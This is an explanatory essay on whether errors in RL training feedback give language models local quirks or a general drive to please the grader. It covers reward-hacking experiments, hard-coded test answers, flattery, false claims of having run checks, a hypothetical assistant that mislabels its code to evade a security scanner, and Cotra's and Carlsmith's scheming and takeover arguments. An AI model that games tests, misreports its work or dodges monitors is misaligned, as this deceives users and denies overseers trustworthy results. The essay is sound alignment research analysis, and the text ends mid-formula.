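# Does flawed training feedback produce local quirks or a general drive to please the grader?

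## What can errors in training feedback do to a model?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, something scores the result, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use it late in training, after the model has learned to predict text by training on a very large body of writing. The scores are an imperfect measure of what the developers want.

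OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an early example, a program that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of learning systems that surprised the people working on them. In many of these, too, the system could score well without doing what the score was meant to reward.

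The boat learned one trick for one game, but a language model trains on many tasks under many scoring methods, each with its own faults. Researchers disagree about what a model learns from those faults. One view is that each fault teaches a narrow habit tied to the situation that produced it. Another is that the model can learn a single strategy that exploits many faults at once, which is to work out what will score well and supply it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) lean toward the second view in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, where they hypothesize that isolated tricks are instances of a general strategy.

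### How reinforcement learning adjusts a language model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment and writes by drawing repeatedly from those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce many different answers. In a typical round of training, the model writes several answers to one prompt, and a grader gives each a numerical score. The grader can be a person, a second model, a set of tests or a written checklist. Gradient descent then makes small changes to the model's internal settings that make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely, by amounts set by the policy-gradient formula.

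"Better" here usually means better than the other answers to the same prompt. In one widely used method, the training signal for answer *i* is its advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a model writes four programs for one problem, and two pass the tests. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four programs pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Because the calculation uses only the rewards, training reinforces a program that passes because the tests are weak as strongly as one that passes because it works.

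In the older method of grading, which Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the reward model's score then trains the language model. For mathematics and code, developers can compare the answer with a key or run the program against tests. For open-ended work, they increasingly have another language model grade the answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for the particular prompt. Developers often add a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point, which limits how far training can follow a faulty score. Lambert notes that many recent reasoning models have dropped the penalty as training runs grew longer and rewards came to look harder to over-optimise.

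### Random errors and systematic errors

A reward error occurs when the grader scores an output higher or lower than the developer would want. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, write this as r_P(x, y) ≠ r_G(x, y), where x is the prompt, y is the output, r_P is the reward used in training and r_G is the reward that would capture the developer's intention exactly. With pass-or-fail grading, an error is either a false positive, which accepts a bad output, or a false negative, which rejects a good one.

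Some errors are random. For a given true verdict, they strike with the same probability whatever the prompt and whatever the output looks like. Imagine tests that reject 20 percent of correct programs and accept 20 percent of incorrect ones, by chance. A correct program then earns 0.8 on average and an incorrect one 0.2. The gap has shrunk from 1 to 0.6, but it still favours correct programs, so training moves in the right direction at a slower pace. In general the gap is

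J = 1 − (false positive rate) − (false negative rate)

and theory predicts slower learning when J is above zero, no learning at zero, and learning in the wrong direction below it. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, report a striking case. A model whose rewards were wrong on 40 percent of questions still climbed from 4.82 to 72.02 percent on a mathematics benchmark, against 75.85 percent with clean rewards.

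The averaging has limits. Another model in the same line of experiments collapsed when only 30 percent of rewards were wrong, although J was still 0.4. Random errors can also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed. But they do not teach the model a particular trick, because nothing in the output predicts when an error will occur.

Systematic errors depend on some feature of the prompt or the output, and a model can learn to produce that feature. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by training two small language models on sums of decimal numbers and planting faults in a perfect checker. One faulty checker accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly". The models learned to open with that word and still reasoned mostly correctly, but soon almost every answer earned full reward and progress stalled. A second checker accepted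 any answer containing "python", and the models learned to write something resembling Python code, followed by an arbitrary number as its supposed output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6 percent with a clean checker, 64.3 percent with the "Certainly" fault and 0.6 percent with the "python" fault.

The damage depended largely on how often the triggering behaviour appeared before training and whether it tended to accompany right or wrong answers. The overall error rate predicted the damage poorly. For example, a checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer initially made fewer errors than one that accepted them on both sides, but it produced worse models.

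Training can only reinforce what a model writes, so it matters how often the behaviour appears. Shang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model with a single prompt, wrong rewards on initially improbable outputs have almost no effect over a limited stretch of training. Gupta and Joshi describe something similar in practice. Leaky tests on a programming benchmark inflated the training score but left accuracy on new problems unchanged. A model may or may not discover how to exploit a systematic error. Stronger models should discover more exploits, since some require skills that weaker models lack.

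*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) holds that real-world grading noise is often systematic. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) acknowledges that its controlled experiments, which inject errors at random, do not model systematic errors such as a checker's persistent blind spots. Lambert's rule of thumb for preference data is that human judgements are "high-noise and low-bias" and AI judgements are the reverse. By that rule, a developer who replaces human raters with an AI judge gets fewer random errors, which average out, and more systematic ones, which a model can learn. Human raters still have some bias, though, including a well-known weakness for flattery.

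### A coding assistant under three flawed graders

Consider an imaginary coding assistant that trains under three graders, each with one systematic error.

The first grader is a set of unit tests, which run the assistant's code on fixed inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. The assistant can see the tests, so it can write a function that recognises those inputs and returns the expected outputs without any working logic. Programmers call this hard-coding, and it is one of two loopholes that *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes to models in its training experiments. Weak tests are common outside such experiments too. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software repairs. For 28.5 percent of the sampled tasks, an automated attacker found a repair that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests.

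The second grader is a reward model that scores the assistant's comments on users' code. It learned from the choices of raters who liked praise, so it scores "this is a very elegant design" above an accurate list of faults. Lambert traces this kind of flattery, known as sycophancy, to preference data that gives too much weight to sounding supportive. In a notorious case in April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o led the model to applaud a user who claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet".

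The third grader is a rubric with the criterion "confirms that the solution works before submitting it". The language model that applies the rubric reads only the assistant's closing report, not the commands the assistant ran. The assistant therefore earns the point by claiming that all checks passed, even if it ran none.

An exploit is a behavior that gains reward through a reward error instead of by doing the task as intended. Hard-coding, flattery and false claims of checking are all exploits. Reward hacking is the use of exploits, whatever the motive.

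Suppose there is a fourth grader that the assistant never encountered in training, a scanner that scores code for security holes. The scanner skips any file labelled as third-party code, and the assistant can see this in the scanner's settings file, which is in the project folder. The table shows what three idealised assistants would do. The intended-goal model pursues what its developers meant, even where the grader rewards something else.

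| Flaw in the grader | Intended-goal model | Model with three local quirks | Reward-seeking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests accept hard-coded answers | Writes a general solution | Hard-codes the answers | Hard-codes the answers |
| Reward model favours flattery | Reviews the code frankly | Praises the code | Praises the code |
| Rubric credits claims of checking | Runs checks and reports the results | Claims checks it never ran | Claims checks it never ran |
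| Scanner skips "third-party" files (new) | Secures its code and labels it truthfully | Writes its usual code and labels it truthfully | Labels its own code as third-party |

The last two assistants behave alike on every flaw that training contained, so their training scores could not be used to tell them apart. They differ only in how they respond to the scanner. Real models would be harder to distinguish. A reward-seeking assistant that overlooked the settings file would write ordinary code and seem to have only a collection of quirks, while a habit of claiming to have run checks might carry over into security reports even if the assistant never considered the scanner. Testing a model on one new flaw therefore gives some evidence of which kind it is, and testing it on several different flaws gives better evidence.

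*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* analyses a similar case, in which a coding agent's reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score. It calls the assistant in the third column a kludge, a collection of separate motives and habits that together earn high reward on the training tasks. A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, says that models that behave very similarly in training can behave radically differently in use, depending on what produced their behaviour in training.

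### Quirk, disposition and reward-seeking

A local quirk is a learned habit, tied to certain contexts, that fits one reward error and involves no thought about the grader. A general exploiting disposition is a tendency to find and use reward errors across tasks, including errors the model never encountered in training. Reward-seeking means choosing actions based on beliefs about what the grader rewards, and it is one possible mechanism behind a general exploiting disposition.

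An assistant that mislabels its files to get past the scanner, and does similar things under other unfamiliar graders, shows a general disposition to exploit graders. That does not prove it seeks reward, because training might instead have taught it to take the easiest route to something that looks finished. It would then hard-code answers, claim checks it had skipped and dodge the scanner without estimating its score. The follow-up post names other possible causes of reward hacking, including a drive for apparent success and a long-term goal that high scores happen to serve. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to change what the model believes about the grader while keeping the task the same, and see whether the behaviour changes with that belief.

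Words like "belief" and "motive" imply less here than they do when applied to people. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats them as a way to predict outputs from inputs and does not claim that anything structured like a belief or a motive exists inside the network.

The distinctions matter first for predicting what a model will do outside training. If the assistant has only quirks, its developers can predict most of its problems from the known reward errors. If it has a general disposition to exploit errors, the known ones are little help in predicting what it will do on the next task, and developers have to consider what any future test, reviewer or monitor might miss. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes rote habits such as hard-coding from reward-seeking and suggests that the habits are probably less dangerous, because they involve less ambition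 and are coherent mainly in familiar circumstances. The post offers no experiment to support this judgement.

The two possibilities also differ in how they respond to repair. Suppose the developers fix the tests so that hard-coded answers fail, and then train the assistant further. If hard-coding is a local quirk, it now lowers the reward whenever it appears and should fade, but the flattery and the false claims would need separate fixes. If it comes from a general disposition to exploit errors, the assistant would lose one way to do so and could start exploiting another error.

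Even a quirk may survive a better grader if it doesn't lower the model's score. When Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one at every tenth training step, models that had stalled mostly recovered their accuracy. In most cases they also kept the trigger behaviour, having learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker was still rewarding the habit on the other nine steps, so the result doesn't show what a complete fix would do. It does suggest that some of the assistant's three exploits would be harder to remove than others, because a hard-coded function fails a sound test, while a compliment added to working code need not lower the score.

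## Why might feedback errors leave only local quirks?

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that a program trained by reinforcement learning does not necessarily want reward, although textbooks often describe such training as teaching a program to maximise a numerical reward. The essay concerns policy-gradient methods, which developers commonly use to train language models. In this kind of training, Turner holds, reward strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action, which makes them more likely to run again in similar situations. The model need not value the reward or even represent it.

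Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. At that moment the robot's network is processing information about rubbish, bins and arm movements, so the press strengthens those computations. If the robot later learned what the button does, it would still have no obvious reason to seize the button, because training never strengthened a habit of acting to get it pressed. A robot that cared about tidying might even avoid the button, since pressing it could retrain the robot to stop tidying.

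Ringer (2022), in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, makes the same point using dogs. A dog that learns to sit for biscuits tastes them and wants more. A model in ordinary reinforcement learning receives nothing like the biscuit. It acts, the episode ends, and the training procedure then computes a score and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Ringer compares this to asking a hundred dogs to sit and breeding only from those that do. The breeder may end up with traits they didn't intend. In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and an agent learned to reach it reliably. When researchers moved the coin to the left, the agent kept running right.

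Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward just as strongly as it selects for reward itself. This is a reply to the usual objection that training selects for high reward and should therefore produce a model that aims at reward. If a robot earns reward only by putting rubbish in bins, one that wants rubbish in bins earns as much as one that wants reward. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their goal in life.

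If this reasoning is right, the imaginary coding assistant would learn three separate habits: hard-coding answers when it can see the tests, praising users' code when it reviews it, and claiming to have checked its work when it writes a closing report.

### The update for a hard-coded answer

Lambert gives the basic policy-gradient rule, which in words and symbols is:

change in parameters = α × (r − b) × ∇ log π(y | x)

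Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model outputs *y* after prompt *x*, and the gradient, ∇ log π(y | x), is the direction in which to move the parameters to make *y* more likely. The reward is r, the baseline b is typically the group's average reward, as in the advantage formula, and the learning rate α sets the step size. The reward affects the update only by scaling the step and setting its sign.

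Suppose the assistant faces a difficult problem with visible tests. It hard-codes the expected outputs with probability p and otherwise attempts a general solution. For simplicity, a single parameter θ = log(p / (1 − p)) controls this choice. The gradient of the choice's log-probability with respect to θ is 1 − p for a hard-coded program and −p for a genuine attempt. Suppose also that p is 0.25 and the assistant writes four programs, two of which pass, so the baseline is 0.5.

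| Program | r − b | Gradient | Push on θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded, passes | +0.5 | +0.75 | +0.375 |
| Genuine, passes | +0.5 | −0.25 | −0.125 |
| Genuine, fails | −0.5 | −0.25 | +0.125 |
| Genuine, fails | −0.5 | −0.25 | +0.125 |

The pushes add up to +0.5. With a learning rate of 1, far higher than in real training, θ rises from about −1.1 to −0.6, and the probability of hard-coding rises from 25 to about 35 percent. Half of the total push comes from the two honest programs that failed, so the assistant drifts towards hard-coding partly because its honest programs are unreliable.

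If hard-coded programs earn R_H on average and genuine ones earn R_G, the average push per program is:

α × p(1 − p) × (R_H − R_G)

The baseline drops out because, as Lambert explains, it makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction. The last factor shows why the habit might stay local. On an easy problem, where genuine attempts always pass, R_H equals R_G and training gives hard-coding no advantage. When the assistant cannot see the tests, its hard-coded guesses mostly fail, so training makes them less likely. Hard-coding should therefore be limited to difficult problems with visible tests, provided the network can distinguish them from other problems. But a real network uses many of the same parameters in every context, so an update made in one can change behavior in another.

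### Why habits might be enough

The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero for an exploit that the model almost never tries, so training may never reinforce it. If the assistant would hard-code one program in a million, and training samples 100,000 programs, the exploit has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing at all. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that many current models probably finish training without trying some exploits that would have been rewarded. It also describes how a model that is penalised a few times for a crude exploit may stop trying anything like it, and so never find a subtler version that the grader would have missed.

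Likewise, if the assistant almost never reasons about what the grader will accept, training has almost no such reasoning to strengthen.

Intended motives, by contrast, have an advantage before reinforcement learning begins. The language model has already learned from a lot of code written by people who wanted their programs to work, and developers may also have trained it on documents describing the behaviour they want. Genuine attempts at the task are therefore common from the start, and reinforcement learning makes them more common wherever the grader is accurate.

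Habits also require less reasoning than seeking reward. An assistant with a habit of flattering users during code review only has to recognise that it is reviewing code. To seek reward, it has to work out what kind of grader it faces, predict what that grader will accept and act on the prediction, and it can go wrong at any step. *The behavioral selection model* suggests that reinforcement learning might favour context-specific drives because they are faster and more reliable. This argument is weaker than it looks, since a reward-seeking model could also rely on habits for familiar tasks and reason about the grader only when a task is new.

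Finally, a model may need only a few habits to earn high reward. A developer might train on a million prompts but score the responses with only a few kinds of reward function, such as unit tests and one fixed reward model. A model with one motive for each kind could then earn the maximum reward, or close to it.

### How a kludge fits together

*The behavioral selection model* distinguishes two ways a motive inside a kludge can be narrow. A motive is sparse if the model always has it but rarely gets a chance to act on it. For example, an assistant might always want to pass incorrect tests, but this affects its code only when a test is incorrect. A motive is context-dependent if the model has it only in certain settings. The post cites an experimental Anthropic model that cared about reward hacking when it wrote code but behaved well in chat. Either kind of motive has to correlate with high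 reward in only a narrow range of situations, so many more motives qualify, including fixed rules and rote patterns that involve no goal.

A kludge can include motives the developers intended. The post raises the possibility that a model keeps those motives but also has less influential, unintended ones that shape its behavior where the intended motives would lose reward.

Suppose the assistant trains on 1,000 tasks. Doing the work as intended earns full reward on 940 of them, while the other 60 reward hard-coding, flattery or false claims of checking. A model with only the intended goal scores 940. A model with the intended goal plus three small quirks scores 1,000, and so does a reward-seeking model. Training therefore favours the last two over the first, but the reward doesn't distinguish between those two. Defenders of the local-quirk view can add that the quirks require a smaller change,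 because the assistant already does the intended thing on 940 tasks and needs to learn only 60 exceptions.

Flawed feedback might also leave an assistant's good intentions intact but change its belief about what the developers want. For example, an assistant that loses reward for refusing to hard-code the answer to an incorrect test might conclude that the developers want hard-coding, and do it for that reason. *The behavioral selection model* notes that if the developers later convince the model that they do not want hard-coded answers, this assistant should stop, while one that had come to want hard-coding for its own sake might carry on.

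Kludges are weak in unfamiliar environments, where the model has no ready habit to use. The argument for a general strategy is based on this weakness.

### When the model is already thinking about the grader

Turner's own account allows for reward-seeking to develop. In one of the essay's examples, a person eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be. The pleasure that follows strengthens that thought along with the person's other thoughts, and the person becomes a little more inclined to act for the sake of reward. In 2022 Turner saw no reason to expect such thoughts early on in an untrained agent, since it would be no more likely to think "putting rubbish away leads to reward" than "putting rubbish away leads to the wall being blue".

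That reply is weaker for language models, because before reinforcement learning begins they have already been trained on a vast amount of text, some of it about tests, examiners, benchmarks and reward functions. Turner has since conceded that training on human feedback may well reinforce thoughts about reward.

The update rule shows how this could happen in a model that reasons in writing before it answers. An output's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (words and word fragments). Lambert notes that methods without a separate value network, a model that estimates the expected reward at each token, typically apply the same multiplier, called the advantage, to every token in the output. Suppose the assistant writes in its reasoning that the rubric's grader will see only the closing report, and then falsely reports that all checks passed. If the output scores well,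 the sentence about the grader receives the same multiplier as the false report.

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, found evidence that reasoning can spread in this way even when the final answers are honest. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each included one incorrect test and told it to pass the tests at any cost. The model special-cased its code to fit a test 28 percent of the time. They then kept only honest solutions, checked them by hand and used them to train the same model without the instruction. On new problems of the same kind, the trained model exploited tests more often than before. When the researchers kept the instruction during training, exploitation fell. Half of the reasoning in the honest examples mentioned the tests, and 32 percent included a stated intention to pass them.

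The effect varied by model. GPT-4.1, which already exploited tests often, did so less after training on the same examples, though still more than when the instruction stayed in. The experiment had only 146 training examples, and the researchers did not try training on the answers without the reasoning, which would have isolated the reasoning's effect. They think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models exploit tests today.

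The experiment supports Turner's view of reward as a reinforcer, but it also shows how training could strengthen thoughts about passing tests even when the labels contain no errors. A reader commented on the post that the gradient favours whatever change most easily makes the same tokens more likely, which could be a different computation from the one that first produced them. The rule that reward strengthens the computations behind an action is therefore an approximation, and it probably holds better for the words of written reasoning than for the underlying processing.

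Defenders of the local-quirk view can also point to the baseline. In this experiment, every honest example made the model more likely to produce outputs like it. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead compares outputs with one another. If answers that mention the grader score no better than answers that do not, the average push towards mentioning it is zero, just as it was for hard-coding on easy problems. Training systematically favours thoughts about the grader only if they increase reward or accompany something that does.

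A model can learn to track reward if its input contains information about past rewards, so Turner's argument would fail in a stronger version that said a model cannot learn this because it never sees reward. Suppose a developer uses policy gradients to train a network to choose between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. With no information about past rewards, the network learns to pull the lever that gave a reward in training and keeps pulling it after the reward moves to the other lever. But if its input includes its recent rewards, and the reward moves often during training, the network can learn to change levers after a few failures, with no further change to its parameters. A coding assistant that runs tests while it works is in a similar position, because the results appear in its input.

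Olli Järviniemi's review of Turner's essay praised it for refuting the idea that models pursue reward by definition. Järviniemi, who considers various forms of reward-seeking very likely, later clarified that it is "totally compatible with the point of the post." Turner also defines "reward optimizer" narrowly, as an agent that would reliably choose reward over a finished task if it could have only one. An assistant that hard-codes answers to make a task look finished does not meet that definition, so exploits of this kind do not refute the essay. But such an assistant could still be acting on its beliefs about the grader, which is enough for reward-seeking.

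The essay therefore shows that reward-seeking is not inevitable, but does not show that it is unlikely. The likelihood depends on how often a model already reasons about its grader and on how much extra reward that reasoning earns, which is none when three habits already earn all the available reward.

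## Why might one strategy of pleasing the grader displace many local quirks?

Three habits help the coding assistant only while the same three graders score its work. In practice, developers keep adding tasks, each with its own scoring method and faults, and a habit that fits one fault is often useless for the next. People who expect a general strategy of pleasing the grader to displace such habits think it will do so because new graders keep appearing.

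In the report *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), Ajeya Cotra imagines a company called Magma that trains a model called Alex on a wide range of tasks, using human ratings and automatic scores. Cotra assumes that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that this kind of training is enough to produce a model that can do scientific research by itself, and that Magma takes only basic precautions against a takeover. Cotra uses the assumptions about racing and precautions as a starting point without asserting that they are true. Cotra concludes that if all three assumptions hold, AI systems are more likely than not to take over.

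While Magma is still in control, Alex learns to "play the training game". It makes its behaviour look as good as possible to its graders, and knowingly disregards what they want whenever that gets more reward. This reward-seeking works because graders make predictable mistakes. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s and Alex had worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would have received more reward for hiding the discovery than for reporting it. Cotra expects modern evaluators to have blind spots too. Hiring more careful evaluators would only change which blind spots Alex has to learn.

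Cotra gives no formula, but the comparison with an honest and obedient model comes to this:

extra reward = (exploits that pay × average gain) − (exploits that fail × average penalty)

A capable model that tries to please the grader scores the same as an honest one if training contains no exploit worth trying, and higher if it contains a few that the model can recognise. This assumes that the model rarely misjudges what it can get away with. A less capable model would often be caught and penalised, so the argument best fits very capable models, which are the ones Cotra had in mind.

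The argument also assumes that training finds the strategy that earns the most reward. Cotra thinks it would be rash to count on a training method being powerful enough to produce a model like Alex but too weak to find a strategy that consistently earns more. In the *Appendices* to the report, Cotra describes evidence that would weaken this view. Researchers would show that a model can recognise red, reward it for approaching red objects, and predict that it will approach purple ones instead. They would need many correct predictions of this kind. The CoinRun agent that ran past its coin would probably not count, because running right had earned it full reward throughout training. A model that never discovers an exploit comes closer to counting, because it misses reward it could have earned.

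Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, is more cautious about reward as a goal. Carlsmith accepts Turner and Ringer's point that training on reward does not by itself produce a model that wants reward, but still finds it natural to take the possibility seriously, for two reasons. First, aiming at reward does produce highly rewarded behaviour once a model understands its training. Second, developers can expose many rival goals by building situations where those goals conflict with reward. For example, a curious model loses reward whenever its curiosity leads it away from the task, so further training should weaken the curiosity.

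Carlsmith also distinguishes models that value reward for its own sake from models that pursue it for some further purpose. Carlsmith calls a model a schemer if it pursues reward to gain power later. For a model that is somewhat better than human, has coherent goals and understands its situation, Carlsmith puts the chance of scheming at about 25 percent. That figure does not cover models that value reward for its own sake.

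These arguments explain why a reward-seeking model might get more reward than one that pursues the intended goal. But a collection of quirks could exploit the same errors, so the arguments do not yet explain why training should favor reward-seeking over quirks.

### From a motive to its own survival

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a December 2025 post by Mallen and Shlegeris, offers a way to compare the candidates. A motive, in the post's sense, makes a model more likely to take actions that it believes will bring about a particular result. The motive's influence is the difference it makes to the model's choices. One illustrative measure is

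influence = KL(model without the motive ‖ model as it is)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Training selects a motive if it increases this influence.

The post then draws a graph of causes and effects for a coding agent. In simplified form it runs:

actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence after training → long-term results

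One can predict how a motive will fare by working out which actions it leads to and how much those actions increase the motive's influence. Reward increases influence through the reinforcement Turner described, and Mallen and Shlegeris ask which computations would keep being reinforced.

| What the model aims at | Position in the graph | How strongly training favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Passing correct tests | Before reward | Partly, since faulty tests and the reward model also pay |
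| A well-tuned kludge | Before reward | Fully, on the training tasks |
| Reward | Just before influence | Fully |
| The reward figure in the log files | A side effect of reward | Fully if the model passes tests to raise it, but not if it edits the log |
| A long-term result, such as more paperclips | After influence | Almost fully, if the model sees that high reward now will help later |

In this simple version of the graph, actions affect selection only through reward. A model that maximises reward therefore also maximises its motive's influence, whatever the task. A kludge can do equally well, but only if its motives happen to have the right strengths for the tasks at hand. On a fixed set of tasks, the graph gives no reason to expect a reward-maximiser rather than a kludge.

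### The argument from new environments

What separates them, according to *The behavioral selection model*, is how they cope with a training environment they have not met before. The argument goes like this:

1. A model with a kludge of habits enters a new environment, where the grader has a fault that none of its habits fits.
2. The model knows enough to work out what this grader will reward.
3. In some of its attempts it acts on that knowledge, and those attempts score better than the others.
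4. Training strengthens whatever produced the better attempts, including the tendency to work out what the grader rewards and supply it.
5. The same thing happens in later environments. Each habit gains only where its own flaw appears, while the general tendency gains in all of them.

Suppose the security scanner that skips files labelled as third-party code is used in the assistant's training, and the assistant makes four attempts at a task. In three, it writes its usual code and scores 0.6. In the fourth, it reads the settings file, reasons that the scanner will ignore third-party code, labels its own code that way and scores 1. The average is 0.7, so the successful exploit is 0.3 above average and each of the other attempts is 0.1 below. Training therefore makes both the false label and the reasoning behind it more likely. Similar reasoning could help with any grader, even though the label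 only helps with this scanner.

Training reinforces the reasoning less as the habit forms. Once the assistant mislabels its files by reflex, attempts score the same with or without the reasoning, so this scanner no longer reinforces it. The general tendency therefore grows mainly after the model first encounters a flaw and before it has a habit for it. Suppose each flaw strengthens its own habit by 10 units and the general tendency by 1. After three flaws, the general tendency has gained 3 units, less than any single habit, but after 100 flaws it has gained 100, ten times as much as any single habit. The next section replaces these invented figures with a calculation from a toy model of environment diversity.

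The argument that training cannot reinforce an exploit the model almost never tries is also weaker in new environments, because it assumes the model finds the exploit only by chance. An assistant that would mislabel a file by accident once in a million attempts might do so deliberately once in four if it has read the scanner's settings and is thinking about the score.

Cotra's *Appendices* contain an early form of the argument. A model loses little by following fixed rules of thumb in narrow training, but Cotra argues that in varied training it does better to work out how to maximise reward in the present episode, and that this advantage grows with how often the situation is unfamiliar. Cotra was replying to a proposal from some researchers to train a model under many different graders, so that their errors would cancel out and leave honesty as the only consistent lesson. Cotra agrees that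 this might make a model less manipulative when it cannot tell who is grading it. But some tactics, such as flattery, work on almost everyone, and a model can often pick up clues about its grader.

This argument has a gap, however, because reward-seeking outscores the intended goal only where the new grader has a flaw the model can find. In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks, it would have earned nothing extra on 940. The intended goal is also general, so a model pursuing it would know what to do in most new environments. New environments therefore put a model made only of narrow habits at a large disadvantage, but the disadvantage is smaller for a model that mostly does what its developers meant and has a few quirks where graders fail, unless it keeps meeting new flaws.

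### General patterns in language models

Language models are the best-known example of general patterns being reinforced more than special cases. Training a model on a passage of text makes that exact passage more likely, but it also strengthens general knowledge that helps predict the passage, such as grammar or how people behave. The passage may never come up again, while the general knowledge helps predict millions of others, so training strengthens the general knowledge more in total. *The behavioral selection model* compares habits to memorised passages and reward-seeking to general knowledge, and adds that language models learn more general patterns as they grow.

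Cotra argues that a model that only had to predict New York Times wedding announcements might manage by memorising every sentence it saw. Training pushes a model towards deeper principles when it has to predict many kinds of writing very accurately, because it cannot memorise enough and rough statistics are not accurate enough. How well this carries over to reward-seeking depends on how varied the graders are. For a model learning about graders, a million different coding problems scored by the same kind of test could be closer to a million wedding announcements than to a million varied texts.

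A single motive that works everywhere may also take fewer parameters to store than a long list of habits, each with its own trigger. Carlsmith doubts that simplicity has much effect on which goal a model acquires, because a capable model has to represent concepts such as reward and honesty anyway, and needs only something like a pointer to one of them to adopt it as a goal. Carlsmith imagines a model with 2^50 concepts (about a million billion), in which an efficient pointer to a typical concept would take at most 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, that is 50 parameters out of perhaps a trillion. Carlsmith is comparing single goals, though, and the difference in parameters between one goal and a long list of habits could be greater.

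### Time, knowledge and timing

Reasoning about the grader takes time that following a habit does not. *The behavioral selection model* attributes the reply already mentioned, that a reward-seeker can use stored habits too, to Vivek Hebbar in 2025. But such a model would have to recognise when to override a habit, or it would behave just like a kludge.

The remaining extra computation could be small, according to Carlsmith's rough figures. If a network performs up to 10,000 sequential steps for each input, ten extra steps of reasoning would use about 0.1 percent of them. Carlsmith made this estimate for schemers, which have to reason that high reward serves their long-term goal, and thought the disadvantage of this extra reasoning probably outweighed any benefit of having a simpler goal. A model that values reward for its own sake can skip that reasoning, though it still has to work out what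 the grader wants.

If a reward-seeker keeps its habits, as in Hebbar's reply, it must store them as well as the general motive, so it no longer saves storage. The general strategy may then control when the quirks are used, without replacing them. In that case the assistant might stop hard-coding as soon as it learned that the tests had changed, while a model with only the habit would need further training to lose it.

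A second objection is that a model cannot aim at its grader's approval unless it knows that it has a grader. Cotra expects capable models to learn this easily because they read about machine learning, help to write training software and receive feedback that contains many clues about the people giving it. Cotra compares such a model to a literature student who knows how a professor's politics affect grades. In 2022 Cotra thought that existing models lacked the awareness to play the training game, but the evidence had changed by July 2026. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, cites several leading models whose intermediate training versions reasoned explicitly about what the grader wanted, without special prompting. Such models have some of the necessary knowledge, although a model can write about its grader without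 those thoughts determining what it does.

A model that knows about its grader can still mispredict the grader's verdict. Training would weaken the model's tendency to guess the verdict in cases where a simple habit would have earned more reward.

Even a well-informed model has to acquire the new motive gradually, because gradient descent makes small changes, each of which has to raise reward. Carlsmith thinks this may prevent gradient descent from turning an ordinary model into a schemer. The path to reward-seeking could be shorter. Carlsmith suggests that a model trained on human ratings may come to care about something like human approval before it understands how its training works. Once it understands, only a small change would be needed to shift that concern to the judgements of its actual raters or reward model. An assistant that flatters users might follow this path if it came to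 want their approval and then to care about its score.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubts that reward would become a goal early enough. Models see text and images throughout an episode but usually do not see their reward, so Ngo expects goals about things they observe directly to form first. A model that already has such goals when it comes to understand reward would more easily pursue reward as a means to them than start valuing it for itself. One answer is that human judgements often differ from real success, so a model that cares only about the task will keep earning less reward than one that also cares about the judgement. This supports the direction of Cotra's argument but does not show how quickly training would produce the change, and a given model's training might end before it starts seeking reward.

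A model may pursue the grader's approval because it values reward for its own sake or, as OpenAI notes in its account of the 2026 study, to protect some other objective, for example by avoiding modification. Either kind of model would have reason to exploit a flaw it had never encountered in training, so the difference may not matter much for predicting exploits.

### Fitness-seeking, the wider family

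The argument from new environments supports any simple aim that leads to the right actions across training, not only reward. Redwood Research calls this wider family fitness-seeking. A fitness-seeker values its own influence on the model's later behaviour, or something that leads closely to that influence, such as reward, for its own sake. The family excludes rote habits, and it also excludes schemers, which want influence to serve a long-term goal. Redwood Research suggests that the extra reasoning scheming requires might disappear if training never needs it, which would leave a fitness-seeker.

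A second member of the family cares only about the return on its current action:

G_t = r_t + γr_(t+1) + γ²r_(t+2) + …

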